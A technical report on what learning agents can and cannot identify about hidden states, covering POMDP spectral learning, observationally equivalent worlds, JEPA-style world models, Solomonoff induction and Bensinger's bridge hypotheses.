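When the agent opens a door, the tiger's new position is random whatever the old one was, so both rows of the transition matrix are (0.5, 0.5) and the matrix is not full-rank. But the agent only needs to find P once. After finding it by listening, the agent can use it to convert the matrices for opening a door to the true coordinates and see that the position resets.

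The pump example needs a further step because each instrument's readings have the same chances in two of the three states. Those two states share an eigenvalue, so the agent could choose any directions within the space they span, and neither instrument alone determines P. Shaw and colleagues therefore take a randomly weighted sum of the matrices P × O(a, o) × P⁻¹ over all full-rank actions and all observations. This is a form of joint diagonalisation, which looks for one set of coordinates in which several matrices are all diagonal. For example, weights of 0.6 on a 1 from the vibration sensor and 0.8 on a 1 from the mains meter give eigenvalues of 1.18, 0.70 and 0.34 for the three states. Two states would share an eigenvalue only if the random weights exactly cancelled their differences. This has probability zero unless the states have the same chances under every full-rank action.

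The agent still needs the lengths of the eigenvectors, which it sets by requiring that the probabilities of all possible observations add up to 1 from every state. Each row of T(a) also adds up to 1, so the row sums of the product O(a, o) × T(a) are the chances of o. The agent can then use these sums to separate each product into O(a, o) and T(a).

### What the guarantee requires

Shaw and colleagues' main theorem assumes unlimited data and a finite number of states. The agent's exploration must not depend on its past observations, although they note that reweighting the data can allow some other ways of exploring. Random exploration must also keep returning to every state without falling into a fixed cycle. If the agent gets stuck in one part of the world, it learns only the dynamics of that part.

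The forward and backward matrices must both have rank equal to the number of hidden states, and the forward matrix must keep this rank when its longest histories are left out. For the backward matrix, this means that no state's forecasts are a weighted sum of the other states' forecasts. The version of the Tiger problem with a "not yet placed" state breaks this condition, because the forecasts from that state are the average of the forecasts from the other two. The Hankel matrix in this version has rank 2, so the agent would conclude that the world has two states.

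This condition is weaker than requiring every action to have a full-rank transition table and linearly independent observation distributions. But the agent can't check it, because both versions of the Tiger problem produce the same record. Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that the rank can be smaller than the number of states even in the smallest POMDP that fits.

The theorem puts two states in the same group if they have the same observation probabilities under every full-rank action. It says that the agent can compute a model with these properties:

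- For each group, the starting values of its states add up to the true probability of starting there.
- For every sequence of actions and observations, the values of a group's states add up to the true probability of seeing those observations and ending in that group.
- The final vector, which adds up the values of all the states, consists entirely of ones.

The values for individual states within a group need not be the true probabilities. If every group contains only one state, as in the Tiger problem and the pump with two instruments, the agent recovers the whole POMDP except the names of the states.

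The restriction to full-rank actions can greatly limit what the agent learns. In the float/reset problem, resetting erases the old position, so it isn't full-rank. With three positions, floating is full-rank but always gives the same observation. All three states then fall into one group, and the theorem guarantees only that their probabilities add up correctly. Shaw and colleagues' version, Sense-Float-Reset, has a third action that gives the same reading as a reset but leaves the position unchanged. This action separates the reset end from the other positions.

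Full-rank actions may be common in robotics because robots' actions sometimes fail. Suppose a gripper opens a closed drawer with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it closed, while an open drawer stays open. The transition table has rows (0.1, 0.9) and (0, 1), so it has an inverse. If the gripper never failed, both rows would be (0, 1), and the drawer's final state would not depend on its initial state. Shaw and colleagues prove that any action that moves each state to one fixed target with probability p, and otherwise changes nothing, is full-rank if p is neither 1/2 nor 1.

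### Tests on small worlds

The method was tested on Tiger, Sense-Float-Reset with three and four states, and a small T-Maze, in which an unreliable sign at the start shows the agent which way to turn later. Each test used 100 random seeds. As the record grew, the learned observation probabilities and the group-level beliefs after three actions both approached the true ones. After 100,000 steps, a learned Tiger model closely matched the real one.

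When they gave each model to the same planning program, the true POMDP, the learned POMDP and the PSR earned about the same reward. They had included rewards among the observations, so a PSR could forecast the rewards without knowing anything about states. These results therefore support the forecasts but don't show that planning needs the recovered states. (That advantage appears when the agent gets a new goal after learning.)

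These were also the tests in which expectation-maximisation predicted well but learned the wrong tables. For Tiger, any two-state model that gives every sequence the right probability is the true model with its states relabelled, so if expectation-maximisation used two states, its forecasts must have been slightly wrong. A small forecasting error can accompany a larger error in the observation model. For example, raising the accuracy of hearing from 55% to 60% raises the chance that two growls in a row agree only from 50.5% to 52%.

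With finite data, the agent also has trouble counting states. Sampling noise gives the estimated Hankel matrix extra rank, so the designer has to choose how large a component must be, relative to the largest one, to count as real. Shaw and colleagues set this threshold separately for each problem, from 0.34 for Tiger down to 0.015 for Sense-Float-Reset with four states. They also varied it on larger T-Mazes, with ten million steps of data and a maximum of 20 components. With their longest sequences, they found these average numbers of states:

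| True number of states | Found with threshold 0.1 | Found with threshold 0.01 | Found with threshold 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 20 |
| 8 | 6 | 8 | 20 |
| 10 | 7 | 10 | 20 |
| 12 | 8 | 14 | 20 |
| 14 | 9 | 20 | 20 |

A threshold of 0.01 works up to ten states, but an agent that didn't already know the number of states would have no obvious reason to choose it. For 14 states the sequences were also too short, so even unlimited data would have given a rank of 13. Longer sequences would help, but the table grows exponentially with their length. The experiments therefore support the method for very small worlds, but for larger ones the number of hidden states the agent reports depends heavily on settings its designer chose.

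Zhang, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs*, note that Shaw and colleagues prove what happens in the limit, but not how much data the agent needs. The theorem Zhang, Amin and colleagues prove covers finite records and any learning method. If a candidate model makes the record nearly as probable as the true model does, its transition and observation tables must be close to the true ones, up to relabelling of the states. How close depends on the length of the record, how clearly the observations and transitions distinguish the states, and how well the agent's exploration covers the actions and states. The basic version of the theorem requires the states' observation distributions to be linearly independent, and the paper extends it to some worlds with more states than observations. A good fit can therefore be evidence that the tables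 are right, but only in a world that meets these conditions.

### Two worlds that no action can separate

Shaw and colleagues also show that no algorithm could always do better than groups. They take Sense-Float-Reset with three states, where state 1 is the reset end, and leave rewards out of the observations. Sensing or resetting yields a 1 in state 1 and a 0 in states 2 and 3, and floating always yields a 0, so states 2 and 3 are aliased under every action. They replace "float" with a new action, float′, that can also jump between the ends. The table gives its transition probabilities in this world and in a second one, which they obtain by a change of coordinates. (The second world's states 2 and 3 have swapped names here to make the comparison easier, and its figures are rounded.)

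| From state | First world: to 1, 2, 3 | Second world: to 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.526, 0.074 |
| 2 | 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.475, 0.126, 0.399 |
| 3 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.526, 0.474 |

Sensing and resetting work identically in both worlds. Since no renaming of the states turns one column into the other, these are different dynamics.

Suppose the agent resets, which puts the world in state 1, then takes float′ twice and senses. The chance of a 1 is the chance of being back in state 1. The world can stay there both times, go to state 2 and return, or go to state 3 and return:

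First world: 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.41

Second world: 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.526 × 0.475 + 0.074 × 0 = 0.41

In the second world, the state changes to 2 more often but changes back less often. These two differences cancel exactly, so after three float′ actions the chance is 0.314 in both worlds.

The match holds for every sequence because state 2 of the second world behaves like a mixture of 95% state 2 and 5% state 3 of the first. From this mixture, the first world would go to state 1 with probability 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.475, the same as in the second world. The mixture also gives the same readings as either of its parts, so no observation can distinguish it from them. The two worlds are therefore observationally equivalent, and the agent can't tell them apart even by choosing its actions.

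Other proportions work too, and some change which transitions are possible. If state 2 of the second world is instead a mixture of five parts of the first world's state 2 and one part of its state 3, the probabilities from state 1 become 0.4, 0.6 and 0, so float′ never jumps from state 1 to state 3. In the first world it does so one time in ten. Even with unlimited data, an agent can't find out whether this jump is possible.

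Shaw and colleagues conclude that observability groups are the best an agent can achieve from a single record. This holds as a general guarantee, but an agent can do better in some worlds. With the original "float", which moves only to neighbouring positions or stays put at an end, the same change of coordinates would give a negative probability. Every three-state model that fits the original problem is a relabelling of the true one, even though states 2 and 3 are aliased there too. The agent can rule out the alternatives because it knows probabilities can't be negative and assumes there are only three states.

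The algorithm merges states that only a non-full-rank action can distinguish. A better algorithm might separate some of these states, because the counterexample concerns only states that no action can distinguish.

### Seeing more after the episode

Some agents get more information in training than they will have later. A robot may learn in a simulator that records the exact position of every object, and then have to work from camera images. A program that schedules jobs in a data centre doesn't know how long a job will run when it assigns the job to a server, but finds out when the job ends. *Learning in POMDPs is Sample-Efficient with Hindsight Observability* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) studies such agents. During each training episode the agent sees only its observations, and afterwards it learns which hidden states it passed through.

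It can then estimate the observation model and the transition probabilities by counting, as with the labelled growls. To make sure it visits every state often enough, the agent adds a bonus to the reward for states and actions it has rarely tried. It needs a bonus for rarely visited states even if it knows the transition probabilities, because it still has to learn what each state looks like.

For X states, Y observations, A actions and episodes of H steps, Lee and colleagues prove that the number of episodes the agent needs to come within ε of the best possible reward is at most of the order of

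(X × Y × H⁵ + X × A × H⁴) ÷ ε²

apart from logarithmic factors. Nothing in this formula measures how informative the observations are, so the result also covers aliased states. They prove too that in the worst case no method can manage with fewer than the order of X × Y ÷ ε² episodes. The finished policy must still work from observations alone, so the agent has to plan as in any other POMDP.

Hindsight would let the agent tell the two float′ worlds apart. From state 1, float′ leads to state 2 with probability 0.5 in one world and 0.526 in the other. After the agent has taken float′ from state 1 about 1,500 times, this difference is twice the standard error of the observed share, and more data can make the agent as certain as it likes. The revealed states are also named, which removes the relabelling problem. But someone or something other than the agent has to identify the states, just as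 someone had to look behind the door to measure the accuracy of the agent's hearing.

*Sample-Efficient Learning of POMDPs with Multiple Observations In Hindsight* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies an agent that never sees the hidden states but, after each episode, receives several more observations from each state it passed through, much as a player can reload a saved position in a computer game. The agent compares the batches of observations from different moments and tests whether they could come from the same distribution. It treats batches that pass as visits to the same state, gives each cluster its own label, and then counts as if the labels were the true states. If all the tests give the right answer, the labels match the true states except for their names.

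This method requires the states' observation distributions to differ, but they don't have to be linearly independent. For example, a listening agent that hears one growl per visit can't distinguish "not yet placed" from an even mixture of "tiger left" and "tiger right". It can with two growls from the same frozen moment, because the two growls agree 50% of the time if the tiger is not yet placed and 74.5% of the time otherwise. Guo and colleagues prove that enough repeated observations always make different distributions linearly independent. The number needed grows as the distributions become more alike.

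Repeating observations doesn't solve every exploration problem. Guo and colleagues describe a world that works like a combination lock, with two hidden states and two possible observations. With A actions and H steps, the number of samples the agent needs grows like A^(H−1), however often it can repeat its observations. For ten actions and six steps, it needs on the order of 100,000 samples.

Repeated sensing also doesn't help distinguish states that have the same observation distribution. In the float′ worlds, states 2 and 3 give a 0 every time the agent senses, so a million extra readings from each visit would leave it with the same set of equivalent models.

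## Continuous sensors and learned world models

An agent that watches a robot arm through a camera faces a different problem from one that hears a growl behind a door. The arm's state consists of joint angles, which vary continuously, and the agent observes them as thousands of pixel values. If z is the state, x is the image and g is the function that maps states to images, then x = g(z). Suppose that g adds no noise and that no two states give the same image, which means no states are aliased. An agent that knew g could then work out the angles from any image, so the only difficulty is that the agent doesn't know g.

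Predicting the images does not remove the difficulty. If T is any invertible transformation of the states and w = T(z), a model with hidden state w and observation function g(T⁻¹(w)) produces the same images, because the observation function first undoes T. If the transition probabilities are transformed to match, the two models also make the same forecasts. For example, an agent might represent a joint by the cube of its angle. This is the continuous counterpart of relabelling, but besides renaming states it can bend straight lines, stretch distances and mix separate quantities together.

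Independent component analysis tries to recover hidden variables by assuming that they are statistically independent. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, showed that this assumption isn't enough to identify them when the observation function can be any nonlinear function. For example, with two observed variables, one can take the rank of the first, meaning the share of cases with a lower value, and the rank of the second among cases that have the same value of the first. These two ranks are independent however the data were generated. Starting with the second variable usually gives a different independent pair, and nothing in the data favours either pair.

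### The rotated Gaussian

The ambiguity remains even if the agent knows the exact distribution of the hidden variables. Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026), in *DSReg*, describe a household robot that has to slide a cup to the left without moving a nearby knife. Let z₁ be the cup's position and z₂ the knife's, and suppose that they are independent and that each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define

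w₁ = (z₁ + z₂) ÷ √2 and w₂ = (z₁ − z₂) ÷ √2

The probability density of z₁ and z₂ depends only on z₁² + z₂², which equals w₁² + w₂². So w₁ and w₂ are also independent, with the same normal distribution. If the cup and the knife drift at the same rate, so do w₁ and w₂. A robot that has learned w₁ and w₂ forecasts every image correctly, but its plan to raise w₁ by 1 and keep w₂ fixed is a plan to move both the cup and the knife by 0.71.

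The angle of rotation can also vary from place to place. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) uses a map that turns each point about the centre by an angle proportional to the point's distance from the centre. A point at distance 0.5 turns by 90 degrees and a point at distance 1 by 180 degrees. Every circle around the centre maps onto itself, so the Gaussian distribution doesn't change, but a straight line through the centre becomes a spiral. A test of how the images change over time can rule this map out, but no test on single images can.

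### Predicting the next representation

A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, contains an encoder, a neural network that turns each observation into a short list of numbers called its representation. Training makes the representation of the next observation easy to predict from the current one. The network does not have to predict pixels, so it need not use capacity on irrelevant detail. But an encoder could make prediction trivially perfect by giving every image the same representation. LeJEPA, which Balestriero and LeCun introduced in 2025, prevents this by pushing the representations towards a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in every direction. It also minimises the average squared distance between successive representations.

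Klindt and colleagues assume a world with N independent hidden variables, each with mean 0 and variance 1, that all change according to the same rule:

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) × noise

The noise is Gaussian, and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much of the old value persists. They prove that if the representations have exactly the required Gaussian distribution, the average squared distance is at least 2(1 − ρ)N. Only the true variables, up to a rotation or reflection, reach this minimum.

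The proof compares how quickly different features of the state lose correlation with their earlier values. The variance of the representation is fixed, so successive representations are close only if they are highly correlated. The variable z has a correlation of ρ with its next value. The expected next value of z² is ρ²z² + 1 − ρ², so the expected value of z² − 1 shrinks by a factor of ρ² at each step. A cubic feature shrinks by ρ³, and so on. Any function of Gaussian variables splits into uncorrelated linear, quadratic, cubic and higher-order parts. With ρ = 0.9, a purely linear representation has a correlation of 0.9. If a tenth of its variance is cubic instead, the correlation falls to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.729 = 0.883. The best representation is therefore linear, and a linear map from this Gaussian distribution to itself can only be a rotation or reflection. This rules out the spiral,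 but not the fixed rotation that mixes the cup with the knife.

In simulations that met the assumptions, Klindt and colleagues measured how much of the hidden variables' variance a linear formula could recover. It recovered 73 to 78% from the raw observations. It recovered more than 99.9% from LeJEPA's representation at every world size from 2 to 2,048 variables. With 4,096 variables the figure fell to 66%, but larger training batches restored it to 99.9%. The encoder's architecture matched the inverse of the observation function in these large worlds, so the result is stronger evidence for the theorem than for an ordinary network's ability to find the solution.

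A rotation does no harm if the agent's costs depend only on distances, such as the distance from the goal. Klindt and colleagues prove that such an agent will choose the same plan in the rotated coordinates as in the true ones. Their result doesn't cover a preference like "move the cup and leave the knife alone", because it treats one direction differently from another.

Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse result, that among worlds with independent variables, a stable distribution and additive noise, the linear guarantee holds only if the variables are Gaussian. If they aren't Gaussian, the most predictable feature of a variable still preserves the order of its values but can distort the distances between them. Klindt and colleagues say that nobody can learn from observations alone whether the world's variables are Gaussian. They note that choosing a Gaussian makes the fewest assumptions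 beyond a given mean and variance, and that sums of many small influences tend to be Gaussian, but they describe these as arguments rather than evidence.

The images can't determine whether the physical variable is the angle z or its cube, z³. If z follows the assumed rule, z³ does not, but a world whose physical variable is z³ can produce exactly the same images. LeJEPA would recover z in both worlds, because the theorem identifies the coordinates in which the dynamics have the assumed form. Only the assumption that the physical variable follows this rule connects those coordinates with the angle an engineer would measure.

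### Separating the cup from the knife

To undo the remaining rotation, the agent needs information that changes when the variables are mixed. Zheng and colleagues use the set of observed variables, here pixels, that each hidden variable can affect, which they call its dependency footprint. Suppose the cup affects pixels 1 to 3 and the knife affects pixels 3 to 5, for a total of six dependencies. The mixtures w₁ and w₂ each affect all five pixels, for a total of ten. The method, DSReg, starts from a representation that is correct up to rotation and looks for the rotation with the fewest dependencies.

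The method provably recovers every hidden variable, up to its sign and its place in the list, if no two footprints are the same and the effects of different variables on a pixel don't cancel out. One footprint may contain another. For example, a lamp that lights all five pixels and a cup that affects three have eight dependencies in total, while their mixtures have ten. But if two variables affect the same three pixels, there are six dependencies both before and after mixing, so the method can't distinguish the variables from their mixtures.

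The experimental results are consistent with this. When two footprints coincided, DSReg recovered the plane that the two variables span but not the variables themselves. On encoders trained from rendered images with eight hidden variables, it scored within 0.001 of a rotation fitted using the true values, even when the representation had 32 numbers instead of eight. In practice, DSReg minimises the total size of the dependencies, estimated at many sample states, because this is easier than minimising their number.

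The condition on footprints is harder to meet than it looks, because a footprint contains every pixel that a variable affects in any state that occurs with positive probability. If the cup and the knife can each appear anywhere in the picture, both footprints are the whole picture and the theorem doesn't apply. The practical method examines one state at a time, so it might still separate the cup from the knife, but the theorem wouldn't guarantee it. Zheng and colleagues have so far tested the method only on simulated or rendered data, and it also makes LeJEPA's Gaussian assumption.

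*I Act Therefore I Am* (Liu, Huang and Shi, 2026) uses actions instead, and doesn't require the hidden variables to be Gaussian. In its setup, each variable's next value depends on some of the previous values, the action and its own independent noise, and the learned model has the same form. Suppose that one action raises the variance of the noise in the cup's position from 1 to 4 and leaves the knife's at 1. The noise terms in w₁ and w₂ then have a covariance of (4 − 1) ÷ 2 = 1.5. A model that requires independent noise can't fit them, so the rotation can be detected.

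The general proof compares the log-probability of the same transition under different actions. In the learned model, this log-probability is a sum with one term for each learned variable, so differentiating it with respect to two different learned variables gives zero. In terms of the d true variables, the same derivative contains 2d unknowns, which describe how the true variables depend on that pair of learned ones. Comparing an action with a baseline action gives one equation. If 2d + 1 actions give 2d independent equations, all the unknowns must be zero, and no true variable can depend on two learned ones. The agent therefore recovers each variable separately, up to its order and an invertible change of scale.

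With Gaussian noise, the equations can be independent only if the actions change both the average next state and the amount of noise. A push that moves the cup further changes the averages of w₁ and w₂ but not their noise. Many ordinary actions are probably more like this push than like the actions the theorem requires.

Liu and colleagues trained their model, action-modulated JEPA, on simulated worlds and scored it by the average correlation between each true variable and the learned variable matched to it. With five hidden variables, the score rose from 0.857 with five action settings to 0.959 with fifty. The theorem requires eleven settings, so partial recovery is possible with fewer. Letting actions change only the averages or only the noise lowered the score, as the theory suggests. Removing parts of the observation lowered it from 0.958 to 0.531.

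Liu and colleagues also ran Action-modulated JEPA on images of a robot arm moving a cube. Its matching score was 0.865 in the run they used to choose the size of its representation. An earlier joint-embedding model scored only 0.485, even though a nonlinear decoder could recover 98.9% of the variance of the physical state from it. The earlier model had kept nearly all the information but mixed the variables together.

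### Learning what the actions do

An agent that has recovered the state still has to learn how its actions change it, and for this it must vary its actions in the same state. Suppose the true rule is z′ = 0.5z + 0.3a + noise, and the agent always chooses a = z. All it ever sees is z′ = 0.8z + noise. Each of these rules fits its data perfectly:

| Rule for the average next state | Prediction if a = z | Prediction if a = −z |
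|---|---|---|
| 0.5z + 0.3a | 0.8z | 0.2z |
| 0.2z + 0.6a | 0.8z | −0.4z |
| 1.1z − 0.3a | 0.8z | 1.4z |

The last rule even gets the direction of the action's effect wrong. More data won't help until the agent does something else.

In *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) extend LeJEPA's guarantee to worlds where actions affect the state. They assume that the next state is z′ = Az + Ba + noise, where z is the current state, a is the action, and A and B are matrices. They also assume that states and actions are jointly Gaussian, that the state's distribution doesn't change over time, and that the observation function is invertible. Their learner predicts the next representation from the current one and the action. Under two conditions, it recovers the hidden state, A and B, all up to one common rotation.

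One condition concerns the state. LeJEPA's theorem gives every variable the same persistence ρ, but real variables differ. If one has a persistence of 0.99 and another 0.9, the square of the first has a correlation of 0.98 with its next value and is more predictable than the second variable. An encoder might then represent the first variable twice and neglect the second. Let R be the covariance matrix of the predictable part, Az + Ba. Zhang and colleagues require that

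smallest eigenvalue of R > (largest eigenvalue of R)²

so that every true variable is more predictable than any nonlinear feature. The proof then runs as it does for LeJEPA. In their experiments with two hidden variables, they moved the smallest eigenvalue from 0.1 to 0.6, past the critical value of 0.36. The errors fell smoothly, without a jump at that value, so recovery doesn't collapse as soon as the condition fails.

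The other condition is that, in every state, the actions vary in all directions. Any amount of variation is enough with unlimited data and perfect training, but if the variation is small, forecast errors that look negligible in training can become large when the agent acts differently. Let σ² be the variance of the action given the state, and suppose the agent's estimate of the action's effect is off by e. The average squared error in its forecasts is then e²σ² while it acts as usual, and e² if the variance rises to 1, which is larger by a factor of 1/σ². With σ = 0.1, the average squared error becomes a hundred times larger.

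Zhang and colleagues tested this with four observation functions and 100,000 transitions in each run. With σ = 0, the learned models predicted well for the usual actions and badly for others. A planner using these models often ended up far from where they predicted. As σ rose towards 1, the planner's average error over 180 reachable goals fell almost to zero.

### One arm, two ways of gathering data

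Reacher is a simulated arm with a shoulder joint and a wrist joint. Klindt and colleagues trained LeJEPA encoders on pictures of it from two sources. The first was isotropic sampling, in which both joint angles vary equally and independently. They drew the angles from a Gaussian and changed them by the rule LeJEPA assumes. The second was 10,000 episodes from a policy trained to reach targets, from which they paired pictures a fixed number of frames apart. They scored all the encoders on the same Gaussian sample of angles.

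| Training pairs | Variance of the representation explained by the angles | Variance of the shoulder angle recovered | Variance of the wrist angle recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic, ρ = 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 (both angles together) | 0.95 (both angles together) |
| Policy, 1 frame apart | −0.39 | 0.71 | −0.03 |
| Policy, 8 frames apart | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Policy, 64 frames apart | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

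A negative value means the linear formula did worse than always guessing the average. The arm and the camera were the same throughout, so the difference came from how the arm moved. The policy often kept the wrist near two positions at its limits. Pictures one frame apart were almost identical, while the two wrist positions dominated the differences between pictures far apart. A gap of eight frames was the best compromise between these two problems.

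The experiment doesn't isolate the Gaussian assumption. The joints also differed in persistence, and in 13.6% of the policy's data the shoulder turned beyond half a circle, where different angle values give the same picture. The scoring favoured the isotropic encoders, because only they had trained on angles from the test distribution, so some of the gap may come from test pictures that were unfamiliar to the other encoders. Klindt and colleagues still recommend that agents gather training data by exploring roughly like an isotropic random walk.

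### Agents that pursue goals

An agent that pursues goals has reason not to explore like that. It tries to bring about some states and avoid others, and the better it succeeds, the less evenly its data are spread across directions.

The Gaussian assumption can still hold when the assumption about varied actions fails completely. Suppose the world is linear with Gaussian noise, and the agent's penalty grows with the square of its distance from a target and the square of its effort. The best action is then a fixed linear function of the state, which is a standard result in control theory. The states stay Gaussian, but the action never varies once the state is given, so σ = 0. Nobody can work out what the actions do from the data this optimal agent produces. The agent must have known A and B beforehand, or have learned them while it was acting less well.

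The agent can learn them without acting at random. If the agent in the example above pursues one goal with a = z and later another with a = −z, it sees z′ = 0.8z and then z′ = 0.2z, and these two equations give the coefficients 0.5 and 0.3. Having many goals gives an agent some of the variation it needs. The theorem of Zhang and colleagues doesn't cover this case directly, because the distribution of states changes with the goal, and the agent has to recover the same coordinates in both periods before it can combine the equations.

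These theorems also assume that observations determine the state, and this assumption fails for reasons that have little to do with goals. A single picture of a moving arm doesn't show how fast the arm is moving or what is behind it. Several pictures in a row can show the speed, but if the camera never sees an object, the agent faces the same problem as in the example of the pump with the unresponsive sensor.

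An agent could also explore evenly at first, then keep the encoder it learned when it turns to its goals. The Reacher result supports this plan less than it seems to, because no agent collected the isotropic data; Klindt and colleagues sampled the joint angles themselves and rendered the images. A real arm would have to move through those positions, which may be slow or unsafe. Random movements would also cover most of its joint angles long before they reached some of the states that matter for its goals, such as one cup stacked on another, which are hard to reach without skill.

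## Simplicity and hypotheses that link experience to the world

A robot can't learn from its camera images whether the physical variable behind them is a joint's angle or the cube of that angle. Most engineers would still guess that it is the angle, because that gives shorter equations. If a preference for simple hypotheses is justified, an agent might use it to answer many of the questions that observations leave open, but the agent first needs a definition of simplicity.

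Ray Solomonoff proposed one in 1964, as part of a general method of prediction now called Solomonoff induction. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that this method essentially solves the problem of how to learn from experience. It treats every program for some fixed general-purpose computer as a hypothesis about what produces the observations. A program of n bits gets the weight 2⁻ⁿ, which is the chance of writing it by tossing a coin for each bit. The probability of a sequence x is then

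M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p)

where the sum covers all programs p whose output begins with x, leaving out programs with superfluous bits at the end. As observations arrive, the agent discards the programs that got them wrong.

An object's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A thousand nines in a row have low complexity because a short loop can print them, while a random thousand-digit number needs a program that contains more or less the whole number. Solomonoff's weights favour simple processes but give every computable process some probability. No computer can calculate the weighted sum exactly, but some programs approach it from below. In theory, the method predicts very well. Rathmanner and Hutter show that the total deviation of its forecasts from the correct ones is limited, even over an endless sequence, and that the limit is proportional to the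 complexity of the true process.

### Odds that stay at 1,024 to 1

Suppose one hypothesis takes ten more bits to describe than another. The prior odds are then 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, in favour of the shorter one. If the two make different predictions, evidence can quickly outweigh this. For example, if the shorter hypothesis gives each new symbol a probability of one half, and the longer one predicts every symbol correctly with certainty, each symbol doubles the odds of the longer one, and after ten symbols the two are equally probable.

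If the two hypotheses make identical predictions, the data D have the same probability under both, and

odds after the data = 1,024 × P(D | shorter) ÷ P(D | longer) = 1,024

The agent is 99.9% sure of the shorter hypothesis before the first observation and still 99.9% sure after a century of observations. The observations don't change this probability, just as they wouldn't change any other prior about an unidentified parameter.

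Solomonoff induction doesn't need such odds for its forecasts, because it adds together the weights of programs with the same output. In an equivalent version of the theory, each hypothesis is a probability distribution over observations, so the three models of the pump and its sensor are a single hypothesis. Rathmanner and Hutter accept this consequence, writing that from a purely practical point of view, only the predictions matter, not the models. An agent that wants to know whether the pump is running has to go beyond the theory, keep the programs separate, and look at what each one computes before it produces its output.

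Even then, simplicity sometimes doesn't help. Swapping "left" and "right" in a single line turns a program in which the agent's hearing is 85% accurate into one in which it is 15% accurate. The two programs are almost the same length, so the agent with crossed wires can't rely on simplicity to find out where the tiger is.

### The choice of programming language

A hypothesis's length also depends on the language it is written in. Suppose hypothesis A takes 40 bits in one language and hypothesis B takes 50. A second language has a built-in command that replaces 25 bits of B with 5 but doesn't shorten A. B now takes 30 bits and A still takes 40, so the odds change from 1,024 to 1 in favor of A to 1,024 to 1 in favor of B.

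Any sequence, however complicated, has a complexity of 1 on some general-purpose machine. Rathmanner and Hutter regard such machines as unnatural, like a computer with one enormous number wired into its hardware. They assume that a short program is enough to interpret any natural language in any other. Changing languages then lengthens a hypothesis by at most the length of the interpreter. But if the interpreter in each direction is 100 bits long, the difference in length between two hypotheses can still change by up to 200 bits.

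The choice of language matters little for forecasting, because it adds only a limited number of mistakes. But when two hypotheses make the same predictions, no amount of data reduces the effect of the language. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that "natural" has no rigorous definition, and that picking the most natural machine as the standard would be circular. Ada and Ben disagreed about the tiger because their priors differed. If they agreed to use the same machine, they would have the same prior and reach the same conclusion, but it could still be wrong.

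### Cai and the coloured tiles

So far, this report has treated the agent as outside the world it models. But a real agent's sensors, memory and computations are physical, so its hypotheses about the world have to cover them. In the essay series *Naturalized Induction*, Bensinger (2020) uses the title phrase to name the problem of designing a reasoner that treats itself and its data as part of the physical world it describes.

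His example is an agent called Cai, who sees colours and tries to predict the next ones. So far it has seen four groups: cyan, yellow, yellow, magenta; cyan, yellow, yellow, yellow; cyan, yellow, cyan, magenta; and cyan, yellow, yellow, yellow. Cai believes it is the black central tile of a three-by-three grid, whose other tiles are white, black or grey and change according to fixed laws. It supposes that the four colours in each group show the tiles to Cai's south, west, north and east, in that order.

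It considers two hypotheses:

| | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|
| Link to experience | Black looks cyan, white looks yellow, grey looks magenta | The same, except that a grey tile to the north looks cyan |
| Laws of the grid | Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, but a white tile between a white and a grey one turns black. A black tile between two white ones turns white, unless it touches a third white tile | Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, and nothing else changes |

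In the third group, the northern colour changes from yellow to cyan. Under hypothesis A, the northern tile really has turned black. Under hypothesis B, it has turned grey, and Cai's senses misrepresent it. Hypothesis A has a simpler link between experience and the world, but hypothesis B has simpler laws.

Bensinger calls the link a bridge hypothesis. It plays the role of an observation model, but it can also connect experiences to the agent's own hardware, or decisions to movements. He warns against putting all the complexity in either the bridge or the model of the world. If complex bridges carry no penalty, the agent Cai could believe that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate rule linking each atom to some elaborate experience. If only the simplest bridges are acceptable, Cai will conclude that the world consists of objects shaped exactly like its own mental states.

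Between these extremes, the choice depends on how much a bit in the bridge counts relative to a bit in the laws. Suppose A needs 60 bits for its laws and 10 for its bridge, while B needs 30 for each. If all bits count equally, B's total is 10 bits lower. If bits in the bridge count double, A's total is 10 bits lower. *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* (Bensinger, 2014) acknowledges that a designer might get these relative penalties wrong. In Cai's case, the mistake would be temporary because A and B later predict different colours, but it would be permanent for two hypotheses that always make the same predictions.

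Simplicity counts more clearly against a third kind of hypothesis. Suppose a hypothesis swaps the northern tile's shades, so that the tile is grey whenever it is black under A, and black whenever it is grey under A. Its laws have special clauses for that tile, and its bridge swaps the two shades back. It makes the same predictions as A, but its laws and its bridge are both longer. It will therefore rank below A under almost any exchange rate and in any language without a bias towards northern tiles.

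### Whether an agent needs bridges

Bensinger argues that an agent needs bridges because its data and its hypotheses are of different types. Cai's data are colours and its hypotheses are about tiles, just as a person's data are sights and sounds while physics describes particles and fields. Without some rule for comparing the two, Cai would never use its data to revise its beliefs. The designer could set the rule in advance, but designers aren't certain how an agent's perceptions arise from physics, and the right rule may change if the agent's hardware does.

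An agent also needs bridges to foresee what could happen to itself. Bensinger contrasts Cai with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which combines Solomonoff induction with the pursuit of reward. AIXI and its environment affect each other only by exchanging symbols. Every hypothesis AIXI considers is about which symbols come next, so it cannot represent an anvil crushing the computer it runs on. Adding programs that halt doesn't solve this, because a program that matches all the data so far and then halts is longer than one that matches them and continues, and AIXI has never seen its data stop. An agent with a bridge from its perceptions to particular hardware can infer that its perceptions will end when that hardware breaks.

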